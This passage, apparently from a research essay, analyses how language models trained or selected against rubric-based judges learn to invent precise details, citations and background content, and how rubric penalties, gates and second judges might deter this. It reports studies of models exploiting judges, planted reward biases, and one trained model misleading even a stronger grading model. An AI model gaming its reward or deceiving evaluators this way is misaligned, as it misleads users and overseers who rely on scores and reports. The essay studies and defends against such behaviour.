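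A much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), deals with the quantity of information. In three experiments, 19 language models tried to persuade 76,977 UK adults on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation, and the researchers compared the results with a control group's.

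Each model received a randomly chosen strategy. Telling models to use facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.60 points on average, compared with 8.34 for simply telling them to be persuasive. Across the strategies, conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, with a correlation of 0.76, but the plausible range was 0.05 to 0.99. Each additional claim corresponded to a gain of about 0.30 points. The researchers checked 466,769 claims and found that the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

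Hackenburg and colleagues show that information-heavy arguments can persuade people even as accuracy falls. They don't show that false claims were more persuasive than true ones, or that people reward invented precision. They randomised the strategy, not the number of claims, so other features of the information-heavy conversations may explain part of the effect. A checkable claim also isn't necessarily an exact one, and the participants were forming opinions, not scoring answers.

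The available evidence doesn't clearly support the idea that model judges acquire such tendencies from human preference data. Training on ordinary preference data made Park and colleagues' judge better at resisting specifics but worse at spotting a missing text. If the judge learned a human weakness from that data, it was a failure to notice missing evidence rather than a preference for numbers.

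## What happens when a model is trained against such a judge?

Training reinforces whatever the judge scores highly, so if answers with invented values score slightly higher than equally good answers without them, each round can make invented values more common. Researchers have repeatedly seen models learn to exploit their judges, but only a few of these researchers counted invented content, and none counted invented measurements or colour codes.

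### How a small bonus becomes a habit

The training loop repeats the steps that Gunjal and colleagues used: the model writes several answers to a prompt, a judge scores them, and GRPO makes the above-average answers more likely. To do this, GRPO first converts each score into an advantage:

advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose the model writes 16 reviews of the sign-up page. Fourteen resemble response A and score 0.7, and two resemble response B and score 0.9. The average is 0.725 and the standard deviation about 0.066, so the advantage is +2.65 for each review with invented values and −0.38 for each of the others.

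If the bonus for invented values were 0.02 instead of 0.2, the advantages would be the same, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap. In practice the reviews would also differ in other ways, so a small bonus would count for less. But it would still favor invented values in every group, while random differences in score would tend to average out across groups.

The effect compounds. As an illustration, if 5 per cent of reviews contain invented values at first, and each update raises the odds of inventing by 5 per cent, the share reaches 87 per cent after 100 updates. Once all 16 reviews in a group contain invented values, they all get the bonus, so it no longer affects the advantages and nothing pushes the model to stop inventing.

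A model with a pixel-sampling tool could earn the same points by measuring, but measuring takes extra steps and can fail. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) similarly argues that if a judge rewards genuine and fabricated reasoning equally, training shifts towards fabrication once that is easier or more reliable. A model with only a screenshot can earn the points for measurements only by inventing values.

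### Choosing answers and prompts by score

A judge can have the same effect without any training. Many systems generate several answers and show the user only the one with the highest score. If each review has a 10 per cent chance of containing invented values, the chance that at least one of 16 does is:

1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.81

If the reviews are otherwise equally good and the judge rewards exact values, users will see invented values 81 per cent of the time, even though the model produces them only 10 per cent of the time.

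Prompt tuning can have the same effect. A developer might try ten versions of an instruction and keep the one with the highest average score. Under the sign-up rubric, "give exact values" would beat "describe only what you can see". The developer may never notice that the winning prompt scores higher because it encourages the model to invent details.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) provides direct evidence that a prompt can have this effect on citations. Naboulsi put 900 questions about US case law, scientific literature and medicine to 12 versions of open-weight models. Some versions were base models, which have had only pretraining. The rest had also had post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and match people's preferences.

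Asking for citations sharply raised the rate of fabrication in the post-trained versions but lowered it in the three base models. The two effects differed by 47.8 percentage points. A fourth base model, added later, fabricated more when asked for citations, and the difference across 15 versions was 41.5 points. Asking for a longer answer did not account for the whole effect.

Overall, the fabrication rate rose from 4.8 per cent in base models to 56.7 per cent after post-training. Naboulsi also trained a simple preference model on surface features of citations, without any information about which citations were real. It preferred the post-trained models' answers 86 per cent of the time, mainly because they contained more citations.

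Naboulsi's verdict on whether this is reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven". The study's prediction that fabrication would rise most where it was most tempting did not hold. Post-trained models may also invent citations simply because they follow instructions, even ones they can't honestly carry out. To show that the reward was responsible, researchers would have to change it and retrain the models.

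*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) tracks fabricated claims during reinforcement learning. One model learns to persuade another, for example by arguing a murder case from a fixed list of evidence, and some of its claims have no basis in that evidence. The researchers attribute these partly to deception, where the model recognises that a claim is unsupported, and partly to hallucination, where it doesn't. Later versions of the model were worse than earlier ones at identifying the same fabricated claims, so a model trained this way may be a poor choice for checking its own details. However, the model being persuaded was not scoring with a rubric, so the results may not carry over to judges that do.

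### Credit that a stronger panel rejects

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, from the data and evaluation company Scale AI, studied training against rubric judges in detail. It measured whether answers met the criteria that a judge said they met, but did not check them for invented specifics.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts, each with its own rubric. For each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the same answers with the same rubrics, but the model never trained on the panel's scores.

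Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had credited since the previous check and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| | GPT-4o-mini as judge | GPT-OSS-120B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
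| New credit rejected by the panel, medicine | 39% rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| New credit rejected by the panel, science | 63% rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weaker judge, about two-thirds of the new credit was for criteria that the whole panel considered unmet. When the researchers repeated that run with larger models, of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share again started near 39 per cent and rose by about 25 points.

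The share could rise even if the model were not learning to exploit the judge, because as real improvements run out, a larger part of any new credit comes from the judge's random errors. But random errors alone would not keep raising the total score, and the weaker judge's scores rose sharply while the panel's levelled off.

The result was similar on HealthBench, an outside medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. The model trained with the weaker judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The model trained with the stronger judge finished at 0.316.

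The researchers sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the judge's mistake. In 36.0 per cent, the answer met only part of the criterion, and in 34.6 per cent, the judge gave credit for something the answer only implied or left out. In the remaining 29.4 per cent, the judge accepted a related idea or a broad match with the topic when the criterion required something more precise. A judge makes a similar mistake in reverse when it accepts "#3B82F6" because the button is blue, without checking the exact shade.

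They also found a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They had the model write answers after seeing the rubric, then measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood rose and fell with the panel's scores (correlations between 0.91 and 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of them. The training judge's scores peaked at or near the end of every run, so they couldn't be used to decide when to stop.

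### When the judge is right and the rubric is incomplete

The Scale AI researchers distinguish two reasons why a rising score can mislead. A judge can credit a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or it can correctly apply a rubric that omits an important fault. The sign-up rubric has the second problem, so even a better judge would credit response B.

The researchers compared the medical model before and after training with the stronger judge to see whether incomplete rubrics had skewed the training. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 per cent of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 per cent when it did not. The table shows the panel's average ratings without the rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7.

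| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

A possible explanation is that presence-based criteria made up 90.2 per cent of the rubrics' weight, while criteria that check for errors or forbid something made up only 8.6 per cent. During training, the share of presence-based criteria that the model met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share it met of those that check for errors or forbid something fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. For prohibitions alone, such as a rule against fabricating eligibility criteria, the share fell from 59.4 to 53.0 per cent.

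The answers also grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. For a given prompt, answers that met more presence-based criteria tended to contain more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20). But the share of claims that were incorrect was almost unrelated to the number of criteria met (−0.01). So the extra errors may come mainly from answers making more claims, rather than from each claim being less reliable.

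The fall in factual correctness doesn't necessarily mean a higher error rate, because the panel's instructions tied that rating to the number of false claims. A long answer could therefore score lower than a short one with the same error rate. Under the same instructions, a short, accurate answer should beat a long list with several mistakes. The panel had no prompt-specific rubrics, but its general instructions penalised the faults that the rubrics mostly left out.

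The comparison still shows that a model can score better on a rubric while getting worse by another reasonable standard. It doesn't prove that the shortage of negative criteria was the cause, because the researchers did not train a model on rebalanced rubrics. They also ran each configuration only once.

### Planting a bias to see whether the model finds it

Ordinary judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a model is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by adding a known bias themselves. Their system, CHERRL, calculates the reward as:

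training reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 × b

Here b is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen feature in the answer and 0 otherwise. The researchers can therefore track the ordinary score and the bonus separately. They can detect exploitation when the training reward keeps rising but the ordinary score stalls or falls.

Researchers trained Qwen3-4B on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions, and planted four biases in each: particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise, and a particular format. None of these rewarded numbers, names or other specifics. The model learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs.

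| Task | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Health | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means it was more common in good answers. On each task, the model exploited a bias sooner when the feature's odds ratio was higher. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces such a feature along with the good answers that contain it, before the model has learned to exploit the bonus. With only three runs per task, the pattern is tentative, and even the highest ratio is barely above 1.

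Exploitation then spread quickly in every run except the one with the format bias. When the researchers asked the untrained model to produce each feature, it succeeded with the format in 66 per cent of trials and with each of the other three in at least 95 per cent. They conclude that a model is slower to exploit a feature that is hard for it to produce.

If these patterns hold more widely, models should easily learn to invent precise details. Good reviews often contain exact values, so the odds ratio is probably high, and any model can write "24px". Researchers could test this by planting a bonus for colour codes in CHERRL and giving the model screenshots without a measuring tool.

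The model also gained less real ability, or lost some, when it exploited a bias. Its HealthBench score rose from 42.8 to 47.4 after training without a planted bias, but only to 44.4 with the bias towards particular words. With the bias towards self-praise, it fell to 36.1.

### The "Key context" case

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Jinyan Su, 2026) describes an accidental case with an ordinary judge. The project trained four models with each of four mixtures of rewards, for 16 runs. In one run, Qwen3-4B trained only on HotpotQA, a set of questions with short reference answers, and GPT-4o compared its answers with the references. After about 400 steps, Qwen3-4B's scores suddenly rose, even on SimpleQA's factual questions, which it had not trained on.

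On a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions, GPT-4o marked 31.3 per cent of the trained model's answers as correct, up from 5.3 per cent before training, but only 6.7 per cent contained the reference answer. When GPT-4o marked the same answers five more times, the scores averaged 33.1 per cent and hardly varied, so the high score was not due to chance in the marking. The training curve peaks much higher, at about 95 per cent, and the post doesn't explain the difference.

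The model had begun to write long answers with headings and bullet points. On HotpotQA, 55 per cent of its answers contained a fabricated section headed "Key context", compared with at most 13 per cent in any other run. The invented content was background information and did not necessarily include exact figures. The result is worrying because the judge was given the correct answer.

Su then tested whether formatting alone could raise the scores. GPT-4o added headings and bullet points to existing answers, with instructions not to change their content, and then judged them again. The untrained model's score on SimpleQA rose from 5.3 to 17.3 per cent, and the scores of two models from other runs rose by about as much. Su concludes that the judge gives higher scores to answers with structured formatting and that the trained model's high scores came from its formatting.

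The test supports the first conclusion better than the second. Formatting raised the untrained model's score by 12 points, but training had raised it by 26. The fabricated sections might account for some of the remaining 14 points. Su could have checked this by removing those sections from the trained model's answers and keeping the headings, but the test only added formatting.

The test may also be flawed because GPT-4o has more factual knowledge than a small model and might have corrected some answers while reformatting them. The post reports no check for this, such as counting how many reformatted answers contained the reference answer.

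Su later switched to a much shorter judging prompt and has not seen the problem since. But the original prompt produced the problem in only one of 16 runs, so its absence doesn't prove that the new prompt prevents it.

### Judges that reason before scoring

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether a judge is harder to exploit if it reasons before scoring. They used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality and trained smaller judges to imitate its scores. They then trained other models against those judges and had gpt-oss-120b score the trained models' outputs.

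Models trained against judges that gave a score without reasoning eventually earned nearly full marks from those judges, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger judges only delayed this. Giving a judge rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b brought its scores closer to those of gpt-oss-120b, but models trained against that judge still exploited it.

Models trained against reasoning judges earned high scores from gpt-oss-120b, but when the researchers read a sample of one model's answers, they found that it had learned to mislead gpt-oss-120b as well. The same answers scored very well on a public benchmark with GPT-4.1 as the judge. A high score from a second judge is weak evidence of quality if the same deception can work on both judges. The study measured general quality and deceptive answers, not invented specifics.

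### Rubric Dropout

A rubric that stays the same throughout training gives the model a fixed target. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) changes the target by randomly leaving out some criteria at each training step. The method always keeps at least three criteria, and scores all the answers in a group on the same ones so that the comparison is fair. It needs no extra calls to the judge.

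They trained Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters on medical and science prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a stronger judge for evaluation. Without dropout, the stronger judge's medical score for the largest model peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72 per cent.

The table gives averages for that model between steps 400 and 600. Overclaimed criteria are those the training judge accepted and the stronger judge rejected.

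| Share of criteria dropped | Medicine: stronger judge's score | Medicine: overclaimed | Science: stronger judge's score | Science: overclaimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 40.4% | 50.4% | 37.3% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 38.9% | 56.8% | 29.8% |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 37.2% | 57.4% | 29.5% |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it, and dropping 60 per cent of the medical criteria gave a worse score than dropping none. The best medical scores during training were almost the same with and without dropout (31.5 and 31.2 per cent). A developer who regularly checks the model with a stronger judge might therefore do nearly as well without dropout by stopping training at the peak. Almost every configuration had only one run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

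Yang and colleagues did not count invented specifics. Their closest result is for science criteria about citations, where the stronger judge accepted less than 1 per cent with or without dropout. The answers may have had no citations, or only unsuitable ones.

The sign-up rubric has four criteria, so dropout could remove only one at a time. On steps without the criterion for specific values, responses A and B would tie. On all other steps B would still win, and A would never come out ahead. Yang and colleagues show that, before GRPO standardises the scores, dropping a fraction f of the criteria changes an answer's average lead over its group as follows:

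average lead with dropout = (1 − f) × lead with the full rubric

The lead shrinks but doesn't reverse. The researchers suggest that dropout works by making the reward for any single criterion less consistent, though they present this as intuition rather than an established mechanism.

Removing some criteria would not help if every criterion rewarded specificity. If a rubric required spacing in pixels, colour codes, font weights, font sizes and corner sizes, a response that invented all five would outscore an honest one that left them out, whichever criteria remained.

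Yang and colleagues also tried dropping similar criteria together. If three criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50 per cent chance of removal, all three disappear only 12.5 per cent of the time when dropped independently, but 50 per cent of the time when dropped as a group. Grouping them improved the stronger judge's scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. But the method groups criteria by similar wording, so it might not put "gives colour codes" with "gives font sizes". It also splits up any group that covers too much of the rubric and always keeps at least three criteria, so it could not remove a demand for specifics that runs through the whole rubric.

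The harm also depends on whether a criterion states the correct value. One medical rubric in the study requires the answer to give the peak age for an elbow injury as "2 to 3 years", so an invented range would fail. The criterion "Gives specific measurements or values" accepts any number. Dropout can make that criterion count less often, but it can't penalize an invented number.

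## How should a rubric penalise invented details?

Response B leads by two points because of one line in the sign-up rubric, "Gives specific measurements or values". A rubric writer can change that line in four ways: count only values that the input supports, give credit for honest estimates, deduct points for each invented value, or fail any response that contains one. Penalties work only if the judge catches enough of the invented values, and a judge that makes mistakes will also penalise good reviews.

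### Four versions of the criterion

All four versions need a definition of support. For reviews of web pages, it could read:

> An exact value is supported if it appears in legible text in the screenshot, in a stylesheet or design file that came with the task, or in the recorded output of a measuring tool. It is not supported just because it is common, looks plausible, roughly matches the image, or is presented in the response as the reviewer's measurement.

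The final condition is needed because a model that can invent "#3B82F6" can just as easily write "sampled with a colour picker". The judge therefore has to look for the measurement in the tool's own record.

The judge should also quote its evidence. For each exact value in the response, it should copy the value and then the text that supports it, or write "no source found". The quotation has to support that particular claim. For example, "24-hour support" in the footer of a screenshotted page doesn't support a padding value of 24.

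The first version only rewords the original line:

> The response gives exact, supported values for colour, spacing and typeface (2 points, split equally among the three). Quote each value and its source. Give no credit for a value without a source.

With a bare screenshot, no response can earn these points, so A and B tie at 7. To keep scores comparable across tasks, the judge can first decide whether the criterion applies, and leave its points out of the total when it doesn't. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) used this two-step judgment to choose among 20 candidate criteria for *RuCL*, a method for training models to reason about images. One criterion, about colours and shapes, applied to only 18.8 per cent of their questions. Without the first step, it would have counted as a failure on most of the others.

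The second version gives credit for honest uncertainty:

> Colour, spacing and typeface each earn 2/3 of a point if the response gives an exact value with a source, gives an estimate labelled as one, or states that the value cannot be determined. A response that estimates must give a useful range or category and explain the basis for it. A response that states a value cannot be determined must name the missing material, and earns nothing for that value if the task supplied the material. The judge must quote the words that earn the credit.

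Suppose response C calls the button mid-blue, estimates the padding at 20 to 30 screenshot pixels "judging by eye", and says nobody could identify the exact sans-serif font without the stylesheet. It earns both points and scores 9. Adding "approximately" to an invented number would not qualify.

One of the 20 candidate criteria allows a similar tolerance in counts. It requires an exact number for fewer than about ten distinct objects, but for a dense crowd it accepts an estimate within roughly 10 to 20 per cent, or a range such as "50-60". A rubric for design reviews could set a comparable tolerance for distances.

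The third version adds a negative criterion to the first:

A rubric should tell the judge to deduct 3 points for each exact value that the response states as fact without support. For each deduction, the judge should quote the value, list the material they searched and write "no source found". The judge should not deduct anything for a marked estimate, and should deduct only once for a value that the response repeats.

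The fourth adds an automatic failure condition, or gate, to the first:

> Score the whole response 0 if it states a colour code, a distance in pixels or a font weight as fact, and the task supplied only a screenshot in which no such value is legible. Quote the value. Do not apply this rule if the reviewer had a measuring tool. If you are unsure whether the value has a source, send the response to a second judge.

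The table shows scores on a scale from 0 to 10. The two columns for response B give its score if the judge catches all three invented values or none of them.

| Version | A | B, all caught | B, none caught | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported values only | 7 | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| Credit for honest uncertainty | 7 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Deduction of 3 points each | 7 | 0 | 9 | 7 |
| Automatic failure | 7 | 0 | 9 | 7 |

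A judge that accepts all of B's values gives it 9 under every version. Better wording may make that mistake less likely, especially if the judge has to quote a source, but a judge might still cite the blue button as the source for "#3B82F6".

The first version also leaves B with nothing to lose, because it has no penalty.

### How large a deduction has to be

Suppose an invented detail earns b points when the judge misses it and costs c points when the judge catches it. If d is again the judge's detection rate, the expected gain from inventing it is:

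(1 − d) × b − d × c

Inventing pays while this is positive. To deter it, the penalty has to satisfy:

c > b × (1 − d) / d

In the sign-up rubric, each of the three details earns b = 2/3 of a point. If the judge catches one in five invented details, the penalty must exceed (2/3 × 0.8) / 0.2, or about 2.67 points, so the third version deducts 3. The formula has the same form as Kalai and colleagues' penalty for wrong answers, with the chance of escaping detection in place of the confidence threshold.

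| Share of inventions caught | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.17 |
| 50% | 0.67 |
| 20% | 2.67 |
| 10% | 6.00 |
| 5% | 12.67 |

The required penalty rises steeply as the judge catches fewer invented details. At a detection rate of 5 per cent, it exceeds the rubric's total points. If scores can't fall below zero, a deduction of 12.67 points has the same effect as a gate, and a larger deduction has no further effect.

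Credit for honest estimates lowers the penalty needed. If a marked estimate earns e points, an invention has to earn more than that to be worthwhile, so the condition becomes:

c > ((1 − d) × b − e) / d

If an estimate earns half credit (e = 1/3) and the detection rate is still 20 per cent, the penalty only has to exceed 1 point. If an estimate earns full credit, as in the second version, no penalty is needed, because an invention would earn no more than an honest estimate even if the judge never caught it.

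Giving credit for estimates that are marked as such works only if the model sometimes writes them, because training can reinforce only what the model writes. If its responses contain no marked estimates, the developer may first have to ask for them in the prompt.

### When one invention fails the response

A gate puts the rest of the response at risk. Without any exact values, a response like A scores 7. One invented value raises that to 7.67 if it escapes notice and lowers it to 0 if it doesn't, so the expected score is:

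(1 − d) × 7.67

This falls below 7 once d exceeds about 8.7 per cent. A 3-point deduction deters the same invention only when d exceeds about 18 per cent, so the gate works with a less capable judge.

If the judge catches each invention independently, a response with three of them gets through with probability (1 − d)³. At a detection rate of 5 per cent, the expected scores are:

| Inventions | Score if none caught | Chance that none is caught | Expected score |
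|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.00 | 100% | 7.00 |
| 1 | 7.67 | 95.0% | 7.28 |
| 2 | 8.33 | 90.3% | 7.52 |
| 3 | 9.00 | 85.7% | 7.72 |

Each extra invented detail still raises the expected score, even though the score drops to zero if even one is caught. Three invented details no longer raise the expected score once the detection rate reaches about 8.0 per cent.

Assuming that the judge catches each invention independently makes the penalty look more effective than it probably is. A judge that doesn't check the source of the colour code probably won't check the source of the padding either. If it catches all three inventions or none, the expected score at a 5 per cent detection rate is 0.95 × 9, or 8.55, and inventing three details raises the expected score until the detection rate passes 22 per cent.

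A gate also has less effect on weak responses, because they have fewer points to lose. For a response otherwise worth 2 points, one invented detail raises the expected score as long as the detection rate is below 25 per cent. A model that reviews pages badly would therefore gain the most from adding invented values to its reviews.

### Which inventions existing rubrics catch

Some published rubrics have strict gates that would let response B through. *PerceptionRubrics* (Wei, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 1,038 detailed images, with an average of about four "must-right" criteria and six "easy-wrong" ones per image. A model describes each image, and a judge checks the description against every criterion. A description that fails any must-right criterion scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the share of easy-wrong criteria it meets.

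The must-right criteria for screenshots come from a prompt for a "Zero-Tolerance Gating Task". The prompt requires three to five facts that are clearly visible and essential for using the interface. For a settings page, its examples are the title "Settings", the "Airplane Mode" option, the selected "General" tab and the navigation bar at the bottom.

A description must contain all of these, so the gate catches omissions and misreadings. But a description of the sign-up page that correctly gave the title and the "Create account" button could add any number of invented colour codes and still pass.

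The triggers are also well chosen because they don't fail a short, accurate description for lacking detail, so a model has less reason to add any. For natural scenes, the prompt tells the rubric writer to require "a car" even if the image shows a Tesla Model 3, and to leave out colours and materials unless they are needed to tell two objects apart.

Some easy-wrong criteria do forbid specific invented details. A model writes these criteria by comparing eight descriptions of an image with a checked reference description and looking for common or severe errors. In the prompt's example, the image shows a black cat on a refrigerator with a banana-shaped magnet. One model wrote that the cat was a dog and another that the magnet was an apple, so one criterion is that the response "must NOT mention the presence of a dog or an apple". An invented wine bottle wouldn't break any rule. The judge couldn't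 detect it on its own, because it receives only the description and the criteria, not the image.

*V-Rubrics* has the same limitation but a harsher penalty. It labels each criterion essential, important, optional or pitfall. A pitfall describes a likely hallucination or reasoning error that the response should avoid. When the judge confirms that a response contains one of these errors, the response loses its credit for the final answer as well as for the other criteria.

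Gemini 3 Pro writes the pitfalls before the model in training answers, so it has to predict what that model might invent. But a rubric writer doesn't need to predict the value "#3B82F6" to forbid it. The writer already knows that the task supplies only a screenshot, and could write this pitfall:

> The response avoids stating colour codes, pixel distances or font weights as fact. The task supplies only a screenshot, and none of these values is legible in it.

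A judge without the image can apply that rule, because it only has to recognise a colour code, not check it against the button. It could therefore catch a high proportion of these inventions. The rule would miss others, such as a claim that the company has two million users, and it would wrongly penalise colour codes that the page itself displays. The rubric writer therefore has to read the screenshot carefully.

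#### Judges that look for any invention

The "visual presence check" that Chen and colleagues use in training is broader. Their judge receives the image, the question, the correct answer and the model's response. The response passes if every object, piece of text and data point it mentions is clearly visible, and fails if it contains an invented object, a wrong property, a misread number or a false spatial relation. It can mention chair legs hidden under a table, since the rest of the chair implies them, but it can't describe them as wooden if the material isn't visible.

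That last rule nearly bans fabricated precision, because the judge must reject wooden legs even though they are plausible. Strictly applied, it would also reject "24px". It might not reject a colour code, since the blue it stands for does roughly appear in the image. Another of the 20 candidates, which covers attributes, explicitly accepts any colour from the right family, so it would accept "#3B82F6" for a mid-blue button.

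A rule about invented details needs a second test alongside the presence check, because a detail can appear in the source and still be misused. In one of the paper's examples, a geometry problem gives 8 as the distance from a point to one side of a triangle, and the model uses 8 as the height of the whole triangle. The response passes the presence check because the number is in the problem, but it fails a separate criterion, "evidence grounding", because the evidence doesn't support that use of the number.

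Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad (2026), in *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts*, offer the clearest example of weighted deductions, though they grade generated images instead of text. They gave 48 difficult prompts to four image generators. For each of the 192 images, GPT-5.4-Pro wrote a rubric and Gemini 3.1 Pro applied it. Positive criteria earn 1 to 10 points for things the prompt requested. Negative criteria cost 1 to 10 points for faults such as invented objects, illegible text and impossible shadows. The final score is:

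max(0, (points earned − points deducted) / points available × 100)

One prompt describes a mailbox shaped like a car. FLUX.2's image earned 44 of 54 points but lost 5 for extraneous objects or text, 6 for impossible geometry and 6 for garbled lettering, so it scored (44 − 17) / 54 × 100 = 50.0. Without the deductions, it would have scored 81.5.

The criterion for invented objects covers a whole category, "extraneous people, vehicles, signs, text, watermarks, or logos", so the rubric writer doesn't have to guess which one will appear. GPT-5.4-Pro also receives the image before it writes the rubric. Someone grading design reviews could likewise read a response first and then write a criterion for each exact value in it. This would be awkward in training, where all the responses in a group should be graded on the same criteria.

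An extra object is also easier to deter than an invented measurement. The prompt never asked for the object, so including it earns nothing even if the judge doesn't notice it. This makes b zero in the formula, so any penalty is enough to deter it.

#### Measured effects

Chen and colleagues report an average score of 60.06 per cent on seven visual-reasoning benchmarks for their full method, compared with 57.13 per cent for training on correct answers alone. The presence check probably accounts for little of the difference, because the untrained model already passed it on 98.3 per cent of the questions where it applied. The check was also one of four basic criteria that each made up 7.5 per cent of the reward at first. Training then shifted their combined 30 per cent to two harder criteria, and under the reported settings the presence check ended with no weight.

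In *V-Rubrics*, training on answers alone gave an average score of 66.25 across four measures of general and academic ability. Adding rubric scores raised the average to 67.74, and also assigning credit to particular parts of the response raised it to 68.04. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the veto, so the gain could come entirely from the positive criteria.

Both sets of results measure how often the trained models answer correctly, which can improve even if the models invent details just as often. Wei and colleagues, like Abdoli and colleagues, use their rubrics only to compare finished models. Together these papers show that negative criteria and gates are practical at scale, but not that they make models invent fewer details.

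### False alarms

Every gate gives the judge another chance to fail a good response by mistake. Suppose a reviewer with a measuring tool reports 20 correct values, and the judge wrongly flags 2 per cent of correct values. If its errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one is:

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33

A third of these excellent reviews would score zero. Deducting 3 points per flagged value is less severe. The judge would flag an average of 0.4 values per review, so the average review would lose 1.2 points.

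Treating errors as independent probably overstates the damage from strict gates. In the benchmark by Wei and colleagues, where the errors come from the models describing the images and not from the judge, GPT-5.4 met 93.6 per cent of the individual must-right criteria. With about 3.9 criteria per image, it would pass roughly 77 per cent of the gates if its failures were independent, but it passed 79.6 per cent. For the much weaker Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the same calculation gives about 19 per cent, and the real figure was 26.2 per cent. Failures tend to cluster on the same difficult images, so fewer gates fail than independence predicts. A judge's false alarms might cluster in the same way, for example on reviews with an unusual format for tool output.

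One deduction in the mailbox example may be a false alarm. The judge gave FLUX.2's image 10 points because the sign read exactly "1118 PRINTERY RD.", then deducted 6 for garbled characters on the address sign. Its explanation mentions small text on the edge of the mailbox and a slightly garbled "RD", so the two verdicts are hard to reconcile. The doubtful deduction lowered the score by about 11 points out of 100, but the same verdict would have reduced the score to zero if the rubric had used it as a gate.

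Abdoli and colleagues tell the rubric writer to produce criteria that independent graders should agree on at least 75 per cent of the time. They did not check the verdicts against human graders, so the true rate of agreement is unknown. A criterion that barely met that standard might be acceptable for a small deduction but far too unreliable for a gate.

Mistakes in the rubric are worse than occasional mistakes by the judge because they affect every response. *V-Rubrics* acknowledges that if the model writing the criteria misreads an image, the error goes directly into the reward. If a pitfall wrongly listed calling the button blue as an error, a veto would remove the credit from every answer that correctly called it blue.

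#### Narrow triggers, quotations and a second judge

A narrow trigger leaves fewer chances for error. If the gate covers only colour codes, pixel distances and font weights, a review with three such values has a 5.9 per cent risk of an error, instead of 33 per cent, at the same error rate. The fourth version above has a narrow trigger and also exempts any reviewer with a measuring tool. However, a model can still invent details the gate doesn't cover, such as line heights or corner sizes. The third version can cover those with an ordinary deduction.

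False alarms are easier to find if the judge has to quote each detail it calls invented. Chen and colleagues require their judge to explain its verdict with specific evidence before it gives a score. For invented details, that explanation should include the exact value, so that a person or program can check that the response contains it. The rubric should also make the deduction automatic once the judge writes, for example, "#3B82F6: no source found", because the judges in FOCUS sometimes described a fault without lowering the score.

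The judge can prove that a value has a source by quoting that source, but when it finds none, it can only list where it looked. A list such as "legible text, attached files, tool log" at least lets somebody else repeat the search.

A second judge can remove many of the remaining errors, but the result depends on how the two verdicts are combined. Suppose both judges read every response and the gate applies only when they agree. If their errors are independent, the false-alarm rate per value falls from 2 per cent to 0.04 per cent, and only 0.8 per cent of the 20-value reviews fail. But if each judge catches 20 per cent of inventions, both catch the same one only 4 per cent of the time, which is below the 8.7 per cent needed to deter a single invention.

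It would be better for the second judge to review only the values the first has flagged, with the quotations in front of it. If it upheld 90 per cent of the correct flags and 10 per cent of the false ones, the detection rate would fall only from 20 to 18 per cent, while the share of good 20-value reviews that fail would drop from 33 to about 4 per cent. These rates are invented for illustration. Two judges that make the same mistakes would do worse, and Liu and colleagues' trained model suggests that this is a real risk, because it misled gpt-oss-120b and also scored highly with GPT-4.1.

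### Vagueness and blanket hedging

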